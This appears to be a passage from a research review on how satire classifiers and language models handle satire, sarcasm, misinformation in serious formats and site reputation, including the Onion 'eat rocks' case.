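This was a single test with one publisher of each kind, and another pair could have given a much better or worse result. The remaining news in the training data came from two agencies, Reuters and Pressetext, so the classifier had not been trained on newspaper articles. Some of the false alarms may reflect differences between agency reports and newspaper articles.

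Recognising a publisher's style can sometimes help a classifier detect satire. ResFrac's copy of the rocks story kept *The Onion*'s wording, so a classifier that recognised that style might have caught it even on a site about rock fractures. Cwmbran Life is a harder case because it publishes real news for most of the year. Its April Fools' story was probably written in the same style as its real news, which a classifier would have treated as evidence that the town really held the roundabout record.

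### Training against publisher cues

McHardy and colleagues tried to train a classifier to detect satire without relying on clues to the publisher. They collected 320,219 news articles from four German-language sites and 9,643 satirical articles from eleven. Their neural network turns each article into a set of features. One smaller part of the network uses these features to classify the article as satire or not, and another uses them to predict the publisher.

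Ordinarily, the shared network would learn features that help both parts. In adversarial training, the part that guesses the publisher still tries to succeed, but the shared network learns to make its task harder. If *J*ₛ is the error in detecting satire and *J*ₚ the error in naming the publisher, each training step changes the shared network's parameters θ as follows:

θ := θ − η (∂*J*ₛ/∂θ − λ ∂*J*ₚ/∂θ)

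The learning rate η sets the step size. The first term reduces the satire error. The minus sign before λ reverses the other term, so the step increases the publisher error, and a larger λ strengthens this effect.

With λ at 0.2, the F1 for naming the publisher fell from 49.3% to 39.5%, barely above the 37.8% a program would get by always naming the largest newspaper. The F1 for satire fell only from 66.5% to 66.0%, so the network didn't need most of the publisher information it had been using. In a story about letting refugees' families join them only if they bring their mothers-in-law, this version concentrated its attention on the joke, while the ordinary version spread its attention evenly over the sentence. McHardy and colleagues selected their examples, so they don't show how often the attention shifted this way.

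Setting λ to 0.7 removed more of the publisher information but lowered the F1 for satire to 56.6%. Some loss is unavoidable because knowing that an article in this collection is satirical narrows its publisher to one of eleven sites. Removing every clue to the publisher would therefore also remove every clue that the article is satire.

More seriously, McHardy and colleagues split the articles at random, so the same publishers appeared in both the training and test data. They gave good reasons to expect the adversarial version to do better on a new publisher, but they didn't test it on one.

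They also point out a flaw in an earlier English collection, whose training and test data came from different satirical sites but the same news sites. A classifier could learn to recognise the six familiar news sites and label everything else satire. A test on held-out publishers therefore needs both satirical and news sites that the classifier hasn't seen.

### French and Romanian publishers

Ionescu and Chifu (2021) used the 11,570 French articles in *FreSaDa* to train classifiers on one satirical site and one news site, then test them on a different site of each kind. A classifier that used short strings of letters reached 91.2% accuracy, and one that used a French language model reached 96.5%. Even if all of the second classifier's errors had been news articles labeled as satire, it would have mislabeled only about 7% of the news articles.

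These results show that wording cues can carry over from one publisher to another, but the classifiers did not necessarily recognise humour. The names of months and weekdays were among the strongest signs of news, and the French word for a newsroom was a strong sign of satire. These look like editorial habits that two sites happened to share. With four sites in total, it is hard to tell such coincidences from properties of satire.

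In *SaRoCo*, Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu (2021) got much lower scores using 55,608 Romanian articles. They replaced the names in the text with a placeholder because some satirists repeatedly write about politicians from one party or give them mocking nicknames. Their best classifier, a fine-tuned Romanian language model, correctly classified 82.4% of the articles from one group of unseen publishers and 73.0% from another. This nine-point difference is a reason not to rely on any single held-out result.

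In the final test, the model found only 52.5% of the satire, with a precision of 87.5%. It wrongly flagged 7.5% of the news as satire, almost the same proportion as in Stöckl's German test. A simpler network in the same study relied more on slang, insults and popular sayings than on irony or exaggeration. Such a network would probably do badly with deadpan satire, and worse with a sober rewrite like UPI's version of the roundabout story.

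### False alarms on the open web

A false-alarm rate of about 7% has very different consequences in a test that is one-quarter satire and in a search index. If *b* is the base rate, the share of pages that are satire, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Nobody has measured what share of the pages in a search index are satire. Burfoot and Baldwin only give their impression that the web has far more true news than satirical news. If one page in 1,000 were satire, a rate chosen only for illustration, and Stöckl's classifier performed as it did on held-out data, then in 100,000 pages it would find 75 of the 100 satirical ones and wrongly flag about 7,300 of the other 99,900. Only about 1% of the flagged pages would be satire.

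| Assumed share of satire | Share of flagged pages that are satire |
|---|---|
| 1 page in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 page in 100 | 9% |
| 1 page in 10 | 53% |
| 1 page in 2 | 91% |

If one page in 1,000 were satire, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold for even half of the flags to be right. Stöckl's classifier came close to that rate with known publishers, where about 51% of its flags would have been right.

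Human readers would have the same difficulty. Rogoz and colleagues asked ten Romanians to label 200 headlines, half of them satirical, after removing the names. The participants identified 80% of the satire and wrongly flagged 5% of the news. With the same assumed base rate, fewer than 2% of the headlines they flagged would be satire. People do better in everyday life partly because a masthead or familiar web address helps them judge how likely satire is before they read the headline.

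The table also suggests that a classifier could be more useful for some searches than for the whole index. Satire may be a tiny share of the index but a large share of the top results for a question such as how many rocks to eat, so a flag on one of those results would be much more reliable. A search company could therefore run the classifier only on pages retrieved for odd questions with few serious answers. Deleting 7% of legitimate pages would do serious damage, but checking flagged pages against a second source takes only some time and computing power.

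False alarms may also be more common for certain kinds of writing. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four language models to identify fake news. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled real entertainment news as fake more often than real hard news, by 8.8 and 10.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved its false alarms, but the same instruction had little effect on GPT-5.2. Lai didn't test satire, but a satire filter could easily make similar mistakes with true news that is light-hearted or strange.

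### Headlines and other short texts

Classifiers do worse when they have less text. In the French held-out test, the language-model classifier scored 96.5% on full articles but 67.1% on headlines, and the one that used strings of letters fell from 91.2% to 73.9%. The Romanian model scored 68% on the 200 headlines, while the human readers averaged 87%, so the headlines evidently contained information that the model couldn't use.

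A long article is easier to classify because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose each sentence is 1.5 times as likely to occur in satire as in news. One such sentence changes the odds of satire only a little, but ten independent ones would multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Sentences in an article aren't independent, so the actual gain is smaller. Some of the evidence may also reflect the publisher's style rather than the joke.

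Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, compared how well ten small language models separated satire from fake news, using 20,000 titles of Reddit posts with an average length of 83 characters. The best model, MiniLM, classified about 87.6% of them correctly. The collection contained no true news, so the score doesn't show whether MiniLM could tell a satirical headline from a real one. Chhetri and colleagues also divided the posts at random within each category and held out no sources, so MiniLM may have learned the habits of particular Reddit communities.

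Even better models can't fully separate satire from fake news by wording alone, because a program that reads only the story has to give Christopher Blair's invented Trump rally and the AJUAnews copy the same label. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for spotting viral misinformation, makes the same point about any method that looks at linguistic form without the author's intention or the wider context. The tool scores irony and sarcasm, but a high score only marks a text as uncertain. The distinction often doesn't matter for an AI answer, since the rally didn't happen whether Blair or an imitator published the story.

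### Single sentences and current language models

Large language models can classify satire without special training, though early results were modest. In a small 2023 test included in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (De Giorgis, Tietz and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT recognised 28 of 50 sarcastic headlines and 43 of 50 ordinary ones.

The newest benchmark uses even less context. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) started with about 13,900 sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news that people had labelled individually. They used software to translate parts of each sentence into English, German, French or Italian, imitating how bilingual people mix languages, and produced more than 600,000 artificial sentences. For a smaller and cleaner test, human judges selected the 391 best mixed versions of 50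 original sentences.

On those 391 sentences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 59.4% of the time without any examples. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, scored 62.4%, and 73.9% after fine-tuning. Always answering "satire" would have scored 55.8%.

These poor results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would handle a full *Onion* article. The test sentences average 21 words, and generic tags replace the names of people, places and organisations. Satirical articles also contain many deadpan sentences that set up the joke without being funny themselves. *The Onion*'s rocks story would be much harder to recognise as satire from a sentence about American diets than from the one about a five-pound cobblestone. Removing names can also destroy a joke. Burfoot and Baldwin quote a satirical headline that calls Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, a queen, a pun that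 depends on his surname.

Mixing the languages seems to have lowered accuracy less than isolating the sentences did. On the same 50 sentences in plain Romanian, Gemma 4 31B scored 64.7%, only two points higher than with the languages mixed. It scored 70.2% on a larger Romanian test. The 391 sentences are variations on 50 originals, so they provide less evidence than 391 independent sentences would. With 50 independent sentences and an accuracy near 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. GPT-6 Astra could well have scored higher than Gemma on a different 50.

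The models also often mislabeled factual sentences as satire. On the large artificial test set, GPT-5 mini mislabeled 26% to 30% of them, depending on how the software mixed the languages. Fine-tuned models ranged from about 18% to 38%. A system that judged a retrieved page sentence by sentence would therefore wrongly flag satire on almost every page. Retrieved passages are usually longer than one sentence and shorter than an article, so a good test for AI search would use passages of that length.

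The closest published evidence for current models and full English articles comes from a study of how well models explain satire. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) used 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from the Australian satirical site *The Betoota Advocate*. Models were asked to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind each joke and to explain how the satire works. They could search the web, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded their answers from 1 to 5.

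Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about 100 of the *Betoota* articles. Depending on the instructions, they averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the target and at least 4.9 for explaining the satire. The grades are only a rough measure, since three human graders agreed poorly about the quality of explanations. Even so, the models were clearly good at interpreting full satirical articles. However, the questions identified the articles as satire, which is information a search system lacks, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have recognized the satire without being told.

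Four much smaller open models averaged only about 2 for identifying the target. Gupta and colleagues found that these models frequently restated the invented characters and events as fact, even though the task's premise was that the article was a joke. Some search companies may prefer small models because they are cheap and fast. Restoring a lost "satire" label might not be enough to keep such a model from giving a false answer.

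All four small models also identified the type of narrator more accurately in *The Onion* than in *The Betoota Advocate*. Their training data may have included more American satire, or *The Onion*'s narrators may be easier to classify. The same uncertainty would affect a held-out publisher test of any large language model, because the model has probably been trained on *The Onion*. A fair test would need jokes that little-known satirists published after the model's training ended, and real news that sounds just as absurd.

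## Experiments that change the tone or format of a text

A model that can recognise a joke can still answer as if it were true. The GPT-5.6 models explained *Betoota* articles well, but it was clear from the questions that the articles were satire. Researchers can test whether a model treats tone as a warning without such a hint by giving it the same information in different tones and comparing its answers.

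### Sarcastic versions of Wikipedia

In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues (2024) added sarcasm to Wikipedia passages. They took factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test collection, and retrieved passages for each one. They then had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrite the passages. In one version, it added sarcasm and kept the facts. In another, it first changed the facts, including the answer to the question, and then added sarcasm. They instructed the model to make the sarcasm subtle and the errors realistic.

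Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened. Tone and truth can combine in four ways, shown here with invented wording:

| Tone and truth | Passage | Did models answer questions from such passages? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, true | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Yes |
| Sarcastic, true | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and what a well-kept secret it has been. | Yes |
| Sarcastic, false | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1898, and what a well-kept secret it has been. | Yes |
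| Neutral, false | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1898. | No |

In a test of eleven models, sarcasm alone hardly affected their ability to find a fact. The models answered each question from ten passages, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name or number. They averaged 44.9% with the original passages and 45.1% when all ten were sarcastic but true. Seven of the eleven improved slightly, while Llama2-70B, one of the larger models, fell from 50.9% to 48.9%.

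False passages lowered scores more. In one condition, the researchers put a false sarcastic passage directly before each of the first two correct ones. The average fell to 39.7%, and Llama2-70B's score fell to 45.0%. In another, they added the false sarcastic passages to the searchable collection and let the retrieval system select passages. The average was 41.2%, and Llama2-70B scored 46.2%.

Reichman and colleagues conclude that models often fail to take sarcasm as a sign that a passage may be wrong. The condition with inserted passages supports this fairly well, since the models lost about five points, while a model that ignored every sarcastic passage would have lost almost nothing. Some of the sarcastic passages were true, but those had replaced passages that didn't contain the answer, so ignoring them would have done little harm.

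The question-answering tests left out the fourth combination, neutral false passages, so they can't separate the effect of sarcasm from the effect of falsehood. If such passages had lowered the average to 30%, the sarcasm would have partly protected the models. If they had lowered it to the same 39.7%, tone would have made no difference. The researchers had such passages, because Llama 3 changed the facts before it added the sarcasm, but they used them to test a sarcasm detector instead.

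The order of the passages mattered, at least for the small model Llama2-7B. It scored 41.4% when the false passages came before the correct ones and 45.5% when they came after, almost the same as its 45.6% on the original text. The false passages were equally sarcastic in both positions, so order seems to have affected this model more than tone did. If search systems have the same weakness, a piece of satire does more harm when it ranks first than when it ranks third.

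A sarcastic tone didn't keep passages from ranking first either. About 4.5% of the enlarged collection was sarcastic, but sarcastic passages took between 9.7% and 16.2% of the top places, depending on the retrieval system. The researchers had rewritten only passages that already ranked among the top 200 for some question, so the sarcastic passages were more relevant than the average Wikipedia passage. Their larger share of the top places therefore doesn't mean that retrieval systems prefer sarcasm.

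Sarcastic encyclopedia entries are also an imperfect stand-in for satire. They contain wrong dates and names rather than outlandish claims such as five-pound cobblestones, so a model can't use absurdity to spot the false ones. But their tone is unusually obvious. A small detector trained on Reddit comments classified 96.9% of the passages correctly, compared with 66.9% of real Reddit comments. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

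### A prompt, a tag and a neutral rewrite

The first remedy was a longer prompt telling the model that it was reading emotional text from the internet and should consider the writer's intent. The second was a tag labeling each passage as sarcastic or not. Reichman and colleagues tried correct tags, which they knew because they had made the passages, and tags predicted by their detector. For a third remedy, reported in the similarly titled follow-up *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained a model to change the emotional tone of text and used it to make every passage neutral.

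These are the results for Llama2-70B:

| Method | Original passages | Sarcastic, true | False sarcastic passages inserted | False sarcastic passages retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 46.2% |
| Intent prompt, correct tags | 52.0% | 49.8% | 46.6% | 47.8% |
| Intent prompt, predicted tags | 47.6% | 46.4% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Intent prompt, predicted tags, neutral rewrite | Not tested | 52.3% | 47.2% | 48.1% |

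In the 2024 paper, predicted tags mostly did better than the ordinary prompt, but for Llama2-70B they did worse in all four conditions, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The detector is right about 97% of the time, so its errors seem unlikely to explain the drop. Something else may have differed between the runs, such as the position of the tag in the prompt. Averaged over the eleven models, predicted tags recovered only 0.8 of the roughly five points lost to inserted false passages, compared with 1.2 for correct tags.

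Separate tests of the intent prompt and the tags on Llama2-7B are more informative. The prompt alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points when false sarcastic passages were inserted, but also by 3.6 points on the original passages, which contain no sarcasm, so most of the gain probably came from more careful reading in general. The tags alone made practically no difference on the original or the true sarcastic passages, but added 2.4 points with inserted false passages and 1.6 with retrieved ones. The researchers stress the prompt because its effect was larger, but the tags helped only where some of the sarcastic text was false, as a genre cue should. This modestly supports putting a "satire" label next to a passage, though the evidence comes from one small, old model.

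Neutral rewriting resembles what UPI's journalist did to the Cwmbran roundabout story. In one published example, a Reddit user mocks a shop by calling it "Glorious Best Buy" and pretending to defend its price of $1999.99. The neutral version simply reports the price of "the Glorious Best Buy computer", which would give a reader little reason to suspect a joke.

Reichman and colleagues tested the rewriting on four models in 2025. Compared with the intent prompt and predicted tags alone, it improved accuracy on true sarcasm by an average of 2.8 points. In the two conditions with false passages, it made almost no difference on average. (The paper's text reports a change of -0.35 points with inserted false passages, but the figures in its table work out to +0.35.)

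These averages combine very different results from individual models. With inserted false passages, rewriting lowered Llama2-7B's score by 3.1 points and raised Llama2-70B's by 4.5. Part of that gain only offset a drop caused by the predicted tags. The two Qwen2 models scored slightly higher with the ordinary prompt and the sarcasm left in than with any of the remedies.

Reichman and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a trade-off. A neutral tone makes true information easier to read, but it removes a signal of trustworthiness that the model "occasionally uses". The results for Llama2-7B fit this explanation, but those for Llama2-70B don't. The trade-off looks worse for satire than in the experiment. A sarcastic review may contain a correct price worth extracting, but the central claim of an *Onion* story is false, so rewriting it has little benefit and may remove the cue that it is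 a joke. A system that rewrites text for other reasons could avoid this by running a satire classifier first and attaching any warning to the neutral version.

### False medical claims in hospital notes

Deadpan parody copies a serious format, often with no sarcastic tone to detect or remove, and the format itself may make a false claim more credible. Mahmud Omar and colleagues studied this with medical misinformation in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on the site HealthManagement. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also counts 20 models, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the lead researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

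The study used three kinds of text. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, selected 140 posts containing health rumours from public forums, and checked a set of short invented cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify false medical information. In a commentary on the study for Science-Based Medicine, the physician Henry Miller reports that the models accepted 32% of the false claims overall, 46% in discharge notes and 9% in social media posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag it.

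HealthManagement's summary and the Mount Sinai announcement both describe different false claims in the forum posts and the discharge notes, although Miller describes the forum posts as the same claims in a casual style. The forum rumours included putting garlic in the rectum, which sounds odd in any format and which many websites have probably debunked, while the discharge notes' suggestion to drink cold milk sounds like ordinary advice. Each discharge note also has only one false sentence among accurate ones. The study therefore can't show how much of the 37-point gap comes from clinical language. To measure that, the researchers would have to put the milk claim in a forum post and the garlic claim in a discharge note.

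Another part of the study kept the claims the same but changed how the prompt presented them. When the prompt suggested that a claim was popular, models' acceptance fell from about a third to about an eighth. When it attributed the claim to a senior doctor, acceptance rose slightly, to 35%. Some wording, such as an appeal to popularity, can therefore make models less likely to accept a claim. But the appeal was in the researchers' question, and a model may react differently to the same words in a web page.

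Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6%, and newer models may accept even fewer. But every prompt in the basic condition included an instruction to look for errors, while the instruction in a search system's prompt is usually to give an answer, so the same model might accept more false claims in ordinary use.

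### What makes a web page convincing

An older experiment found that a serious style hardly matters. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and web pages that argued for each answer. A model read one paragraph from each side, without web addresses, dates or page headings, and had to answer from the text alone. The researchers then calculated each paragraph's win rate:

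win rate = comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with the paragraph / all comparisons with that paragraph

The researchers paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and tested each pair in both orders. They also had a language model edit the paragraphs and measured how the win rate changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. Making a paragraph more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when the only change was an opening line stating which question the text was about.

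The headline of a satirical story can work much like that opening line. *The Onion*'s headline about geologists who recommend eating at least one small rock per day answers the question of how many rocks to eat almost in the user's own words. A serious page about digestion or minerals would rarely match the question so closely. Relevance would then favor the satirical story both in the ranking and when the model weighs the retrieved passages.

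Wan and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. GPT-4's choices did not correlate strongly with how closely a paragraph matched the question, so the link with relevance did not hold for every model. Nearly all the paragraphs were probably serious to begin with, so adding references made a competent text only slightly more formal. The experiment didn't test the much larger difference between a forum post and a research paper.

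### Parodies that copy a serious format well

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared document styles while keeping the false conclusion the same. They tested "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, on 100 research tasks. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it in the style of a research paper, a news story, a blog or a social media post. No report reached the false conclusion without a false document, but an average of 54.7% adopted it when one was included. The share varied substantially with the document's style and the authority of the institution behind it.

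This is better evidence that format affects which claims a model accepts than Omar's own comparison is, because every version supported the same conclusion. But a paper usually contains more detail than a post, and that may matter as much as the format. The documents' writer also tried to be convincing throughout, whereas a parodist leaves clues that the text is a joke.

Before the test, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check each document, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Some of the same models powered the research agents that later treated the documents as true, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the agents' failure.

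*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) comes closest to testing a parody with a clue in it. Models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source described a plausible method but reported an impossible result, a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a retention rate of about 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. Someone who knows statistics would find the claimed precision as suspicious as an absurd detail in a parody.

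The researchers measured how far the model moved from the other sources towards this one:

reliance = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the single source's number, and *c* is the average of the other sources that took a position. A reliance of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the single source. In one example, the other sources gave a retention of about 82%, and the source with the impossible interval gave 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still settled on 52% to 55%. An estimate of 53% gives a reliance of 0.88.

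Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics gave it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 the customer-retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval every time. In the group chat, it questioned the interval in 15.4% of its reasoning traces and usually endorsed the source anyway. A source that imitated a method badly, using technical jargon from the wrong field, had hardly more influence than one that gave no method.

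Instructions to check the numbers helped some models. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, because models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. That description seems overstated for Opus 4.5, whose reliance on the source fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. Sonnet 4.5's reliance fell by about the same amount in both cases. Telling the models to think carefully, without mentioning statistics, made little difference.

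A serious presentation can influence a model even when only the user vouches for it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared the effect of a false answer from a lookup tool with that of a user's report that the tool had returned that answer. The report swayed most models nearly as much as the tool did.

A model can reject a false claim in a convincing format if it has already learned that the claim is false. For example, it can reject a well-written paper that recommends eating rocks. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed its position on clearly false claims, regardless of who made them or what evidence they cited. Grok, xAI's model, also changed little on most such claims, but it moved somewhat towards accepting one about the flavouring MSG when the prompt attributed it to the World Health Organization and a randomised trial.

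A model has no background knowledge against which to check a claim about an invented disease or a town's roundabout record. A skilled parodist can present such a claim in a format that the model treats as reliable. The only remaining clue may be a single impossible number or a comic name in the acknowledgements, and the model may leave that clue out of its answer even if it could explain it when asked.

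## Experiments on site reputation and repeated claims

A reader who can't check a claim can still consider the reputation of the site that published it, meaning how reliable the site generally is. Anyone who knows *The Onion* can dismiss its story about eating rocks without knowing any geology. Language models learn a good deal about well-known sites in training, so they could do the same if the system passes them the site's name. Researchers have tested models' ability to assess a site's reputation, and how much reputation affects their answers when two sources disagree. Reputation does affect the answers, but repeating a claim can affect them more.

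### Model ratings of news sites

In *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* (2023), Yang and Menczer gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked it to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. They supplied no articles, so the ratings had to be based on the model's training. It rated 7,282 sites at a total cost of about $3, and the 241 it failed to rate were mostly obscure. Its ratings agreed moderately with those of human experts, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean an identical ranking, and 0 no relation).

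The experiment included 53 sites from a list of satirical publishers kept by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organisation that rates news sites. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 recognised 41 of them (77%) as satirical. It described seven as misleading or fake, rated two as highly credible and failed to rate three. Mistaking satire for fake news does little harm in a search system, because either label is a reason not to repeat the story, so only the two high ratings were dangerous mistakes. But all 53 sites were prominent enough to appear on MBFC's list and in a ranking of popular websites, and a model would probably recognise a smaller share of little-read satirical sites.

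Yang and Menczer also asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about a satirical story in which Donald Trump sues his grandchildren for breaking confidentiality agreements they had signed as infants. Bing identified the site and explained that the story was satire. So at least one search chatbot could use a satirical site's name to recognize satire when it had the original page, a year before Google's Overview recommended eating rocks.

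A later version of the study covered nine models from three companies. The larger models declined to rate little-known sites more often, while the smaller ones made more errors. Declining is sensible, but a search system may not give the model that option. Yang and Menczer warn that making a model answer from unfamiliar sites could spread false claims, and cite the rocks answer as a well-known failure.

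A credibility score doesn't distinguish satire from lies. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (2024), a study of the language of news, puts the satirical *Beaverton* in the same "non-credible" group as Breitbart and Your Newswire because satire can mislead readers. This grouping may be good enough for a filter, but a system that stores only the score can't tell a user that a story was satire. A single score also can't separate comedy from journalism at publishers that carry both, such as *Esquire* and Radio France.

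Models can also rate a site by its content, and they seem to need little of it. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the homepages of 2,302 English-language sites, about half of which were rated reliable by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but less often for the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated a third of the reliable sites unreliable.

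When the researchers supplied only the address, the F1 score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore reach most of their agreement with NewsGuard without reading the page. The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), widened the comparison to six models and human evaluators. According to its summary, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *The illusion of judgment in LLMs*, the models may rely on "lexical associations and statistical priors" more than on reasoning about the context.

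When Loru and colleagues asked the models to justify their ratings with keywords, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 often gave "local news" as a reason for trusting a site. If that association determined the ratings, it would have helped local satire such as Cwmbran Life's roundabout story. However, keywords that a model produces on request are only weak evidence of what determined its rating.

### Guessing from an unfamiliar name

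A model that has never encountered a site may still rate it confidently. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected examples from two models. Llama 3.3 rated a site called Migration Center as medium credibility, partly because the name suggested that it specialised in British immigration. MBFC rates the site's credibility as low.

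Google's Gemma 3 justified its rating of Good Day Temple, a site rated low by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), by describing a charity in Temple City, California. It said the charity gave food and clothing to poor families, published its annual reports and had four stars from a charity evaluator. Eldifrawi and colleagues call this justification a hallucination. Llama 3.3 rated the site low because it had no information about the site, and this happened to match MBFC's rating. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often models invent a reputation.

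The same study gives a rough idea of how well a much newer model, GPT-5.5, judges site credibility. The researchers asked it to sort 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility, with 20 sites in each group. It was right about 56% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. That figure covers both unfamiliar and familiar names, because half of the sites were new and the other half were established sites for which the researchers had collected only recent articles.

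Eldifrawi and colleagues got 92% on those 60 sites with a system that analyzed the articles without the site's name. A language model checked each article against search results and looked for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. Articles from the site's most recent year had full weight, those from the year before had half, and those from two years before had a third. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, then turned the weighted totals into a rating. Unlike GPT-5.5, the tree had been trained on MBFC's ratings of other sites, which may explain some of the 36-point difference.

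Reading a new site's articles is a better way to rate it than guessing from its name, but it doesn't find a lone joke on a serious site. In the researchers' own data, the system classified one of 18 CBS Sports articles as misleading and one as mixed, yet with recent articles counting for more, it rated the site "high" for factual reporting. MBFC gives CBS Sports the same rating, so the system was right about the site, but its rating would have been a bad guide to the misleading article. Averaging across ResFrac's articles would also hide its single *Onion* story.

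### When the masthead and the article point in different directions

A model's knowledge of a site's reputation is useful only if it affects the answer by the right amount. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested models that can read images, using screenshots of articles on dull subjects such as railways and vaccine storage. They varied which of eight publications' names appeared on the same article, and asked each model to answer yes or no to whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source.

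The researchers measured the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", which is positive when "yes" is more likely. When only the name was changed, the log-odds for Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, fell from +6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. Under the four reputable names, the badly sourced version still averaged +1.58, or about an 83% chance of "yes". Under the four less reputable names, the well-sourced version averaged −1.00, or about 27%. In a statistical model of the scores, the name mattered 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. Yet Qwen2.5-VL could detect weak sourcing. When the researchers asked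 whether an article cited specific sources, its answers depended mostly on the content and not on the name.

The wording of the main question makes this result look worse than it is, because it asks about the news *source*, and a newspaper's name is excellent evidence about that. A person who saw one poorly sourced article in *The New York Times* might also answer that the paper is generally credible. The name might have mattered less if Liao and Cao had asked whether the article was true. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the name's dominance by 89%, which also suggests that the name's influence depends heavily on how the model understands the task.

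The outlet's name had more effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models, and the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.4 to 3.4. For Qwen2.5-VL, a bare web address worked almost as well as a masthead, with a ratio of about 1.5. Of the cues surrounding an article, a search system is most likely to keep the address, because it needs one to link to the page.

### Invented sources with conflicting facts

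Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented the facts and sources for their experiments because real newspapers have political reputations and a model may have already learned which of two real claims is true. They tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things from an existing collection. From these they made 7,440 conflict pairs, each consisting of two tables that were identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, which had been changed to something equally plausible. They gave a model both tables and a question about that detail, and it had to choose answer A or B.

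The researchers attributed the tables to four kinds of invented source:

- a government body, such as the civil registry of a fictional town
- a newspaper with a typical name, such as the *Herald* of a fictional town
- a person with a common American name, such as Natalie Kennedy
- a social media user with a name like GrantedMortal7505

They ran each pair without sources and then with them. The preference for the source of table A is the change in the probability that the model gives to answer A:

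preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 55% probability when neither table has a source. If attributing A to a civil registry and B to a social media user raises this to 70%, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model had for A regardless of source. Because models tend to favour an answer based on its position, the researchers also showed every pair in both orders. They then averaged the results over all pairs.

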